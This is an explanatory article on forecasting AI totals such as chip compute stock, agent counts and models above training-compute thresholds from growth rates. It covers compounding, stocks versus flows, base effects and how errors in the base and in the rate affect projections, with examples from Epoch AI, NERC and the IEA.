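# Forecasting AI totals from growth rates: compute, agents and models

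## What does it mean to forecast a total from a growth rate?

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence start from a growth rate and end with a total, such as the number of chips, agents or models by a certain year. A typical starting point is a finding that Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported on October 29, 2026, on the *AI chips* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates, among other things, how much hardware the AI industry buys. They found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which means that it doubles about every nine months. AI chips are processors specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models requires.

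The finding that quarterly sales grow 2.5 times a year isn't enough to forecast how much AI computing capacity there will be in 2028. A forecast also requires a starting amount, because the same growth rate can apply to a small amount or a large one. And a person who asks about 2028 probably wants to know about all the chips in existence by then, not just those sold in one quarter.

The *base* is the starting total to which a forecaster applies a growth rate. The *growth factor* is the multiple by which a quantity grows in a year, so a growth factor of 2.5 turns a base of 100 into 250 after one year. This is growth of 150%, since the original 100 were already there. People who write "grew by 250%" often mean 150%, and this mistake makes a large difference after a few years. The *doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double at a constant growth factor. A *stock* is the total in existence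 at a date, such as all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025. A *flow* is what a period adds to the stock, such as the chips that Nvidia and its competitors sold in the last quarter of 2025.

### The arithmetic of compounding

If the growth factor is constant, the total after T years is

N(T) = N₀ × r^T

where N₀ is the base and r is the growth factor. The exponent is there because each year's growth multiplies the previous year's result and not the original base. With an invented base of 100 and a growth factor of 2.5, the totals after one, two and three years are 250, 625 and about 1,563. Nearly two thirds of the whole three-year rise comes in the third year, so a forecast of this kind leans most heavily on the part of the future that is furthest away.

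T doesn't have to be a whole number. Over a quarter of a year the multiple is 2.5^0.25, or about 1.26, so growth of 2.5 times a year is the same as growth of about 26% a quarter.

To apply the formula to chips, forecasters need a unit that covers different makes. They usually use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100e by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

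AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario of AI development, has all the parts of the formula in one sentence. The base is 10 million H100e, the growth rate is 2.25 times a year for three years, and the total is 100 million by the end of 2027. The exact product is 114 million, so the published total is evidently rounded.

Doubling time follows from the same formula. Set r^T equal to 2, take logarithms of both sides, and solve for T:

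doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln r

For an annual growth factor of 2.5, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.756 years, or just over nine months. Conversely, the annual growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of nine months gives 2^(12/9), or 2.52, which differs from 2.5 only because of rounding.

A third notation, orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, is the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth factor, so one OOM is a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on November 5, 2026, gives several trends in all three notations. The last column below is calculated from the growth factors, assuming each holds for three years.

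| Quantity | Growth factor | Doubling time | OOM a year | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | 15.6 |
| Computing used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.7 | 125 |

Doubling times can make trends look closer together than they are. A quantity that doubles every nine months grows about 16-fold in three years, while one that doubles every 5.2 months grows about 125-fold, even though the doubling times differ by less than a factor of two.

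Charts of these trends nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, and steady compounding produces a curve that bends upward ever more steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the formula shows what happens to the curve:

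log N(T) = log N₀ + T × log r

On a log scale, a total that grows by a factor of r each year rises by the same amount, log r, every year, so the points lie on a straight line. The line's slope depends only on the growth factor, and its starting height depends only on the base. Two quantities that grow at the same rate from different bases make parallel lines, so you can't tell from the slope alone which line a quantity follows.

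Forecasters also use this in reverse, by plotting past data on a logarithmic scale, fitting a straight line and calculating the growth factor from its slope. In January 2026 Epoch AI did this for the H100e sold each quarter since 2022 and got a growth factor of 3.3, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The lower October figure of 2.5 covers only the period since 2024, so it leaves out 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew by a factor of roughly six a year. Forecasters can fit a straight line even to points that curve, but its slope is then a kind of average over periods with different growth rates.

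### Stocks and flows grow at different rates

A stock and its flow can grow by different factors in the same year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, while the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times the capacity installed in 2024. Both figures can be right. When a stock triples in a year, two thirds of the year-end total was added during that year. The stock grew by a larger factor than the flow because so little capacity existed at the start of the year.

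If the flow keeps growing by a constant factor and few chips drop out of use, the stock's growth factor approaches the flow's. In an invented example, there are 50 chips at the start, and buyers add 100 in the first year, 250 in the second, 625 in the third and 1,563 in the fourth, so purchases grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The stock at the end of each year is then 150, 400, 1,025 and 2,588. It grows by a factor of 2.67 in the second year, 2.56 in the third and 2.52 in the fourth. A large opening stock makes the total grow more slowly than purchases at first. With 1,000 chips at the start, the same purchases would raise the stock by a factor of only 1.23 in the second year.

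If a stock grows 2.5-fold every year, the last two years' additions make up 84% of everything ever added (1 − 1/2.5²). This is one reason Epoch AI can leave most chips from before 2022 out of its count and make no explicit allowance for retired ones without much effect on the total.

A rough estimate for 2028 depends heavily on which growth rate is used. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5 times a year, the rate for quarterly sales, it would reach roughly 310 million by the end of 2028. If it tripled each year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 540 million. Both are weak forecasts because they assume that a rate observed over a short period will hold for three more years. They start from the same base, so the difference of 230 million H100e comes entirely from applying the growth rate of the flow (quarterly sales) in one case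 and of the stock (cumulative sales) in the other.

### Three totals and the people who need them

Forecasters have tried to project three AI totals in particular. The first is the *compute stock*, the total processing capacity of existing AI chips. The second is the number of *AI agents*, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Agents run on chips, so the compute stock limits how many can run at once, but sources disagree about what should count as one agent. The third is the number of AI models whose *training compute* exceeds a fixed threshold. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train one model, and a common threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

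The last of these totals depends on growth less directly than the other two. The threshold is fixed while training runs get bigger. If runs grow fivefold each year, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold will pass it after about 17 months (ln 10 / ln 5 years), and developers with smaller runs will pass it later. The number of models above the threshold therefore depends on how fast training runs grow, how many developers are approaching the threshold, and how far below it they are.

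A growth rate is enough for some purposes. An investor who wants to know whether Nvidia is growing faster than Google only needs to compare their growth rates. Others, such as electricity planners, need a total because they have to provide enough capacity to meet demand. Power station capacity is measured in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which assesses the reliability of the continent's power grid, publishes a forecast each year of how much summer peak demand will grow over the following decade. According to slides on NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, the forecast was 55 GW in 2022, 80 GW in 2023, 132 GW in 2024 and 224 GW in 2025. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that new data centers account for most of the latest increase.

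The same forecast shows how easily a percentage can mislead when its base is missing. The headline figure of "70% higher" in NERC's *2025 Long Term Reliability Assessment Presentation* (2026) compares forecast growth in peak demand of 224 GW with the previous year's forecast of 132 GW. A hurried reader could take it to mean that Americans will use 70% more power. Peak demand is forecast to rise by 24% over ten years, or about 2.2% a year. All of these percentages are correct, but planners have to meet 224 GW of extra demand.

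These totals can also change a lot between estimates. Utility Dive's *Data center interconnection delays complicate demand forecasting* reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, estimated a summer peak of 90.5 to 98 GW, after an earlier report had put it at 112 GW. The earlier figure included utilities' estimates of demand from large new customers. A planner who had only a growth rate for data centers could not detect this reduction of at least 14 GW.

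Planners also can't assume that electricity use grows as fast as computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the chips that companies buy improve at that pace, capacity growth of 2.5 times a year means that the power drawn by newly sold chips grows about 1.8 times a year (2.5 / 1.4). Planners then need a starting figure in gigawatts as well. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of AI data centers in late 2025 at "roughly tens of gigawatts", comparable to the peak demand of New York State, which is a fairly loose starting point for a forecast.

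Regulators also need to forecast a total, but of models rather than gigawatts. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to pick out models for extra obligations, and regulators have to check that the developers comply. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning projected with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They concluded that regulators should have enough capacity to monitor a growing number of models and should stay free to adjust the thresholds. An office with a small staff could perhaps examine a dozen models closely, but it would have to work quite differently with 300. Its director could not predict which number to expect just from knowing that training compute grows fivefold a year.

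The total that interests economists is how much work AI systems do compared with people. A count of agents is of limited use for this, because a million agents that each answer one email do much less work than a million that work all day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* instead converts AI output into *digital workers*. It divides the number of tokens that AI models process in a day by the number that a person in effect processes in a working day of reading, thinking and writing. A token is a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The ratio is the number of digital workers, which the article puts at 7 million, but it applies only to tasks that AI can already do.

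No statistical office publishes a count that could be used to check that number. But an economist studying the effect on wages still needs a total to compare with the size of the labour force. Tenfold growth would turn 7 million digital workers into 70 million, more than the working population of most countries, but it would turn a hypothetical base of 1,000 into 10,000, about as many people as work at one large hospital.

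## When does a growth rate settle the total, and when does it not?

A growth rate can settle a question about a future total if the forecaster knows the starting value, the rate describes the same quantity as the total, and the rate lasts for the whole period. The projected value must also be far enough from the number in the question that plausible errors wouldn't change the answer.

In the *New York Times* of July 29, 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported that the world's data centers held about 20 million AI chips, that this figure would double roughly every nine months, and that the world was on pace for about 200 million by the end of 2028. The arithmetic is correct. Over the 29 months from the article to the end of 2028, the number of chips would grow by a factor of 2^(29/9), or 9.3, to 187 million, which rounds to 200 million.

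The starting figure of 20 million is less certain. The article credits it to Epoch AI, and it matches Epoch AI's estimate of the H100e sold by the end of 2025, seven months before the article appeared. If the figure comes from that estimate, the total has time to double four times by the end of 2028, reaching 320 million. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were also not yet in use. Epoch AI puts operating capacity at that date at about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. In the longer extract that Chip Briefing's *Weekly* prints, the reporters warn that the industry's lack of transparency makes global capacity hard to measure.

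### Rates that belong to something else

The article also counts chips, while a nine-month doubling time is typical of computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months because the number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year. At that rate, 20 million chips would become about 62 million by the end of 2028. The number of chips worldwide may well grow faster than that, but it doesn't have to grow as fast as computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in units and doubled in computing power.

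Forecasters can easily pick the wrong rate, because many AI quantities grow quickly and their descriptions sound alike. Epoch AI presented its January 2026 growth factor of 3.3 as the growth of "total available computing capacity", but it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales, as Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. A reader of the headline would naturally apply the rate to the stock of capacity.

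Other growth rates are less closely tied to the world's stock of chips. By Epoch AI's count, the record size for a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If a stock of 20 million H100e grew for three years at the data center rate, it would reach about 700 million; at the training compute rate, it would reach 2.5 billion. Neither is a usable forecast of the stock, because a developer can build a record-breaking data center by taking a larger share of existing chips, and can lengthen a training run without buying any.

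The capacity of the same chips can grow at different rates depending on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that in the year to autumn 2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6, while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. The measure for agents also includes memory and communication between chips, which improved faster. Over three years, these rates would multiply capacity by 97 and 18, so a forecaster has to decide which capacity the question is about before choosing a rate.

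### Rates that don't last

Even a growth rate for the right quantity can give the wrong total if it changes before the forecast period ends. Quarterly sales grew sixfold in 2023, then by a factor of 2.5 a year. Extending the 2023 rate for two more years would have overestimated quarterly sales by a factor of 5.8, or (6/2.5)². Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in its sales figures.

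The shorter the period over which a growth rate was measured, the less reason there is to extend it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tripling every quarter means growing about 80-fold a year, which Epoch AI calls "almost certainly not sustainable". Starting from $30 billion, revenue would reach $2.4 trillion after one year and $192 trillion after two, more than the world economy's entire output. Few growth rates are so obviously unsustainable. The physical and financial limits that could end the growth of compute take longer to reach, and extending the growth rate doesn't reveal them.

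### How the error divides between base and rate

These failures affect a forecast in different ways, and logarithms make it possible to separate them. Suppose a forecaster uses a base of B₀ and a growth factor of g. The true base is N₀, and the true average growth factor over the next T years turns out to be r. The forecast is B₀ × g^T and the outcome is N₀ × r^T. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives the *log error*:

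ln(forecast / outcome) = ln(B₀ / N₀) + T × ln(g / r)

A forecast of double the actual total and a forecast of half the actual total have log errors of the same size (+0.69 and −0.69). The first term on the right is the base error, which is the same however far ahead the forecast goes. If the base is 25% too high, the base error alone makes the forecast 25% too high after one year and after ten. The second term is the rate error, which grows by the same amount every year.

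In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derive the rate term in the same form for technology costs. They start from the last recorded cost, so they have no separate base term, but they add a term for random variation in growth, which accumulates from year to year.

The rate error overtakes the base error after

T* = |ln(B₀ / N₀)| / |ln(g / r)| years

For AI chips, a reasonable allowance for error in the base is a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI gives roughly this uncertainty for most of its individual sales estimates. Their errors should partly cancel when the estimates are summed, but not knowing how many chips are running adds uncertainty.

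The rate is harder to judge. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises the confidence interval of the January 2026 fit as a doubling time of six to eight months. The ends of this seemingly narrow interval, 2.7 and 4.1 times a year, give multiples of 20 and 69 after three years. The later estimate of 2.5 lies outside the interval, which reflects how closely one steady trend fits the past data and makes no allowance for a change in the trend. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.3, which is a more realistic allowance for the error in the annual growth factor.

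With these allowances, T* is ln 1.5 / ln 1.3, or about a year and a half. Better data on existing chips would help most with a forecast of next year's total, but studying what drives growth would help more with a forecast for 2030. If the two errors have opposite signs, they cancel exactly at T*, so a single accurate forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster had either number right.

### The date of a crossing

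Many questions are about when a total will pass some threshold X. Setting N₀ × r^T equal to X and solving for T gives

T = ln(X / N₀) / ln r

The table applies this formula to a threshold of 100 million H100e, counting from the end of 2025. The growth factors are illustrative assumptions about the stock.

| Base, million H100e | Growth factor | Years to 100 million | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.8 | October 2027 |
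| 16 | 2.5 | 2.0 | December 2027 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | July 2028 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.3 | April 2028 |

Halving the base from 20 to 10 million delays the crossing by nine months, which is the doubling time. This is true for any threshold, because a stock that starts at half the size needs one more doubling to reach it. An error in the base therefore shifts the crossing date less when growth is fast.

An error in the growth rate changes the time to reach any total by the same proportion, so it shifts the dates for larger totals by more months. If compute doubles each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, reaching any given total takes 32% longer (ln 2.5 / ln 2 is 1.32). The delay is about seven months for 100 million H100e and more than sixteen months for a billion.

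### How much margin a question needs

The two errors can now be set against the question itself. Let b be the largest plausible base error and e the largest plausible rate error per year, both as logarithms. The trend settles whether N will exceed X by time T only if

|ln(projected value / X)| > b + T × e

The projected value must differ from the threshold by more than the combined log error. Adding b and T × e is cautious because it assumes both errors go in the same direction. A forecaster who believes the errors are independent can instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which requires a smaller margin.

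The growth rate settles whether the stock will exceed 40 million H100e by the end of 2027. A stock of 20 million growing 2.5 times a year is projected to reach 125 million by then, 3.1 times the threshold. The combined error after two years is a factor of 1.5 × 1.3², or about 2.5. Even if both errors made the projection too high, the stock would reach 49 million, which is still above the threshold.

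The trend can't settle whether the total exceeds a higher threshold of 100 million, the figure that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gave for the same date. The projection is above that threshold by a factor of only 1.25, and the plausible range runs from 49 million to about 317 million. Treating the errors as independent reduces the combined error to a factor of 1.9, which is still larger than that margin. A confident forecast needs other evidence, such as chip orders or factory capacity.

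The same threshold can be easy to forecast for a different date. With these allowances, the stock can't plausibly reach 100 million before the beginning of 2027, and it should have done so by early 2029 even if the base and the rate are both at the low end. The trend doesn't settle the question for the two years in between. The date matters because the projected stock grows relative to the fixed threshold by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the allowance for error widens by a factor of only 1.3. The forecast would fail if growth fell outside the allowance, for example because chip purchases suddenly halted.

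### Comparing two totals

When a question compares two growing totals, people can quote correct figures and still seem to contradict each other. In an invented example, company A has 70 units of computing capacity and doubles it every year, while company B has 10 units and triples it every year.

| Year | A | B | A minus B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 140 | 30 | 110 | 4.7 |
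| 2 | 280 | 90 | 190 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 560 | 270 | 290 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1,120 | 810 | 310 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2,240 | 2,430 | −190 | 0.9 |

B grows at a higher rate throughout, but it ends each of the first four years further behind A in units. In the first year, A adds 70 units and B adds 20. B overtakes A during the fifth year, when B adds 1,620 units and A adds 1,120.

A's lead over B shrinks every year as a multiple, so the two lines move steadily together on a logarithmic chart. The lead in units grows for most of the period, which makes the lines move apart on an ordinary chart. B's managers can therefore say from the start that they are catching up, while A's managers can say that their lead is growing. The logarithmic chart is more useful for estimating when B might overtake A, and the ordinary chart for seeing how many more agents A could run.

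OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing capacity is a real example of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The world total, counting all chips sold, tripled that year to about 20 million H100e, so it must have started at about 6.7 million. OpenAI's share rose from roughly 6% to 8.5%, while capacity outside OpenAI grew from 6.3 million to 18.3 million H100e.

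However, a part can't grow faster than the whole forever. In an Epoch AI illustration, two leading developers hold 20% of the world's capacity, and their capacity quadruples each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. At those rates they would have more than the world's entire capacity before the end of the sixth year, so one of the rates has to change before then.

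For separate totals, the time until the smaller overtakes the larger is

T = ln(A₀ / B₀) / ln(r_B / r_A)

where r_A and r_B are the growth factors. For the invented companies this is ln 7 / ln 1.5, or 4.8 years. If B grew 2.5 times a year instead of 3, it would need 8.7 years. Overtaking dates are so sensitive because they depend on the gap between two growth rates, and a modest error in either rate can be a large part of that gap. Comparisons do have one advantage. An error that affects both totals equally, such as a poor conversion of chips into H100e, drops out of the ratio.

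The margin rule also applies when comparing two projected totals. The gap between them must exceed the allowance for errors in both projections. In year five B leads by only 8%, so an 8% error in either starting number could erase the lead. Farmer and Lafond give a probability instead of a yes or no answer, such as the chance that solar modules will be cheaper than a competing technology by a given date.

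Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute shows how far such a date can move. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025, so the formula has Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in 2028. But the ratio was about the same in 2024, so Anthropic gained hardly any ground between those two years, despite its faster average growth.

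Anthropic then closed much of the gap quickly. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's president had testified that his company would spend $50 billion that year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. These figures don't cover quite the same costs or periods, but they suggest that Anthropic's spending was nearer 80% of OpenAI's. With the same two growth rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI earlier, in about the middle of 2027.

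## How do small or badly measured starting numbers distort a projection?

The log error has separate terms for the base and the growth rate, but errors in the two are often linked because both come from the same counts. A forecaster divides this year's count by last year's to get a growth factor, then multiplies this year's count by that factor once for each year projected. If this year's count is 20% too high and last year's is right, the growth factor is also 20% too high, so a three-year projection is too high by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. If last year's count is 20% too low instead, the base is correct, but the growth factor is 25% too high and the projection is nearly double what it should be (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

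Errors of this size do occur. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two large revisions to its chip estimates in early 2026. Epoch raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, mainly because Google had moved to newer chips faster than Epoch had assumed. It also cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. That cut removed only about 0.7 million H100e from a world total of roughly 20 million, but a forecast of Amazon's chips alone would have started from a base almost 80% too high.

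A *base effect* is a growth rate that is high or low because of the size or measurement of the starting total, not because the process changed. Base effects have several causes, and they can make a forecast too high or too low.

### Multiples of almost nothing

Codex is OpenAI's agent for programming and, increasingly, other office work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of Codex users who aren't software developers grew 137-fold among individuals, 189-fold in outside organisations and 12-fold within OpenAI between August 2025 and June 2026. The article gives no starting counts. It summarises *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), whose growth chart also omits the counts because it sets every group to 1 on August 1, 2025.

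OpenAI's staff have the smallest multiple but use Codex the most. Johnston and colleagues found that almost all active OpenAI workers use it each week. In outside organisations, 17.3% of the people who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex, and among individuals the share was below 1%. The staff's multiple is probably low because they started from a higher level, as OpenAI suggests. If nearly all of OpenAI's non-developers use Codex now, a 12-fold rise means about 8% did in August 2025, and another 12-fold rise is impossible without a much larger workforce.

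For outside organisations, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes the August 2025 share of all users, developers included, as "just above 0%". The share has since grown 173-fold if that means 0.1%, but 35-fold if it means 0.5%. The two starting points would be hard to tell apart on a chart, and in either case the share can grow only another 5.8-fold before it reaches 100%.

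Later user figures give a rough starting count. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about 20% of them knowledge workers and a little over 5% personal users, which makes about 1.25 million non-developers. Dividing that by the growth multiples of 189 and 137 gives a starting number between 6,600 and 9,100. The result is approximate because the 5 million are weekly users, while the researchers' chart counts people active within 28 days. But it suggests that if one large company had given Codex to a thousand office workers in July 2025, it could have lowered the overall multiple by about a tenth.

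A base this small is also hard to measure. Johnston and colleagues drew their chart from a 3% sample of users, which would include only 200 to 270 of those early non-developers. If, say, 100 of them were in outside organisations, chance alone could easily make the starting count 20% too high or too low. The true multiple behind a reported 189 could then be anywhere from about 160 to 240.

How the researchers sorted users may have reduced the starting count further. They classified people by their Codex requests in the 30 days before June 11, 2026. Someone who tried Codex on a spreadsheet in August 2025 and gave up by the winter made no requests in that period, so they would seem to be missing from the starting count. If many early users gave up, the growth multiples are too high.

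A multiple measured from a tiny base is a poor guide to future growth, even when it is accurate. If the number of non-developers, now 1.25 million, grew 137-fold again over the next ten months, it would reach 171 million, more than twice the 72 million knowledge workers that OpenAI counts in the United States. Ten months later it would reach 23 billion, nearly three times the world's population. The same document says that knowledge workers' use of Codex for data analysis was growing 110% week over week. At that rate, one user would become more than 1,600 within ten weeks.

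The multiples also don't show which group accounts for most of the growth. Total weekly users more than quintupled between January 1 and June 1, 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues, so at least 4 million of the 5 million were additional users. Even if all 1.25 million non-developers arrived in those five months, developers made up about two thirds of the increase. A forecast of the computing capacity Codex will need next year therefore depends mostly on developers, unless non-developers use it far more heavily.

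Two published counts are much more useful than a multiple. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as before the release of a new model in early February. This implies a February base of at most about 530,000. In June OpenAI said that Codex's 5 million users were more than six times the number when it launched the desktop app, also in February, which implies a base of up to about 830,000. Both statements can be true because each multiple is a minimum, but we can't tell from them whether users grew sixfold or ninefold by June. The counts of 1.6 million and 5 million show that users roughly tripled between March and June.

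### A surge year in the fitting window

Epoch AI's January 2026 trend, growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, would multiply quarterly chip sales by 36 over three years. The October figure of 2.5 times a year since 2024 would multiply them by 16. Buyers acquired about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so quarterly sales at the end of 2028 would be about 144 million H100e at the January rate and 62 million at the October rate.

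The difference comes mostly from 2023. Epoch AI's January data show this for Nvidia, the only supplier Epoch AI had tracked since the start of 2022. The growth factors below are calculated from those data.

| Third quarter of | Nvidia sales, thousand H100e | Growth factor since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74 | |
| 2023 | 343 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 832 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 2,373 | 2.9 |

Sales grew an average of 3.2 times a year over the three years, or 2.6 times a year if the first year is left out. If a forecaster extends these averages for three more years, sales grow 32-fold at the higher rate and 18-fold at the lower one.

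Epoch AI fitted a line through all the quarters, which gave the 2023 surge more weight than a simple average would. The slope of a least-squares line depends most on growth in the middle of the period, because a rise there separates many low points from many high ones. With four years of quarterly data, growth during the middle two years determines about two thirds of the slope. The data run from 2022 to 2025, so those two years include the 2023 surge.

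Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then settled at growth of about 70% a year. The 2023 jump is one reason sales had reached 4 million H100e a quarter by late 2025, so a projection that starts from that figure already includes it. A forecaster who also includes the jump in the growth rate counts it twice, and in effect assumes that shocks on the scale of ChatGPT will keep recurring.

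Chip improvements arrive in bursts, so a short window starting in 2024 can include too many or too few of them. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. A longer series avoids this problem but includes years when the industry was very different. One such series, from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, shows the total computing power of Nvidia's chips growing about 2.3 times a year from 2019, which would mean 12-fold growth over three years. The lower October figure seems the better guide for the next few years because nobody can point to a coming event comparable to ChatGPT's release, rather than because the line fits better.

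### A record that begins too late

A stock can appear to grow too fast simply because nobody counted what existed before the record began. Suppose that sales have always grown at a continuous rate g, so that sales at time s are a × e^(gs), where a is the sales rate when the record begins. The recorded stock at time t is the sum of all sales since then:

recorded stock = (a / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Its growth rate is current sales divided by the recorded stock, which simplifies to

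g / (1 − e^(−gt))

The denominator is less than 1, so the recorded stock always grows faster than g. The true stock, including the older units, grows at exactly g. The term e^(−gt) is the fraction of the true stock that is missing from the record.

For growth of 2.5 times a year, g is ln 2.5, or 0.916. The last column gives the growth rate at each moment as an annual factor.

| Years since the record began | Share of the stock missing | Apparent growth factor |
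|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 16% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1% | 2.5 |

A forecaster who took the apparent growth rate after one year and extended it for three more would expect the stock to grow 98-fold, when it would grow only 16-fold. The distortion is small after three years of records and negligible after five.

Epoch AI found that the recorded chip stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. Most of that difference is real, because the record's late start left out too few chips to explain it. Nvidia sold about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022. If its sales had been growing 2.3-fold a year until then, all its earlier chips would amount to about 300,000 H100e. Adding them to the totals for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 lowers the stock's growth factor only from 3.0 to 2.9.

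Suppliers that enter the data at different times cause a larger problem. Epoch AI's estimates, which it derives mainly from company finances and analysts' reports, begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. In the January data, recorded sales rise by 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, but the combined sales of Nvidia and Google rise by only 30%. The rest of the increase comes from Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which first appear in the data that quarter.

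Epoch AI judged that the effect on its trend was probably minimal, because the late entrants accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024 and even less before. In its own data, they account for about 25% of the H100e sold in that quarter, although the later cut to the Trainium2 estimate would reduce this share. If they also had a 25% share in 2022 and 2023, leaving them out of those years raised the fitted growth factor by about 11%, and the figure of 3.3 should be nearer 3.0. The effect was smaller if their earlier share was smaller, as Epoch AI believes. The October estimate avoids the problem because all five suppliers are in the data from the start of 2024.

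### Steady additions that look like a slowdown

Base effects can also make a steady process appear to weaken. For example, if a country had 20 data centers and built 12 more each year, the total would rise to 32, then 44, then 56. Its growth rate would fall from 60% in the first year to 38% in the second and 27% in the third.

If a count starts at 20 data centers and rises by 12 a year, its annual growth rate falls from 60% in the first year to 27% in the third. Construction is steady, but a reader who sees only the percentages might conclude that it has halved. Projecting from the first year's rate would give 82 data centers after three years instead of 56. Projecting from the latest rate also gives too high a total, because 27% growth for three more years would bring it to about 115, while adding 12 a year would bring it to 92.

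Additions to the world's stock of AI chips are still growing, so this pattern doesn't describe them now, but it shows how slowly a change in sales would become visible in the total. If buyers kept purchasing a constant 4 million H100e a quarter, the stock of 20 million would still grow by 80% in the first year, 44% in the second and 31% in the third. Few people would infer from 80% growth that chip sales had stopped rising.

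### A fast-growing part inside a slow total

The distortions so far mostly make forecasts too high. A total made up of parts that grow at different rates can have the opposite effect. If a part with share s of the total grows at rate f, and the rest grows at a lower rate c, the total grows at

s × f + (1 − s) × c

When a total has a fast-growing part and a slow-growing part, the fast part's share rises every year, so the total's growth rate rises even though each part grows at a constant rate. A forecaster who extends the total's past growth rate will therefore underestimate later totals.

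Electricity use by data centers is an example. The International Energy Agency, which collects energy data for governments, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and that this had been growing by about 12% a year. It projected that electricity use would grow by about 30% a year until 2030 for servers used mainly for AI, and by 9% a year for conventional servers.

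If AI servers used 15% of the 2024 total and everything else, including cooling, grows by 9% a year, the total grows by about 12% in the first year. That matches its past growth, so the total alone doesn't show that growth will speed up. Extending 12% growth to 2030 gives about 820 TWh. Projecting the two parts separately gives about 890 TWh, with AI servers using a third of the electricity and the total growing by 16% a year by then. The difference is only 9% after six years, but it would be 31% if the same rates lasted for ten. The IEA's central projection for 2030, from a much more detailed model, was higher still at about 945 TWh.

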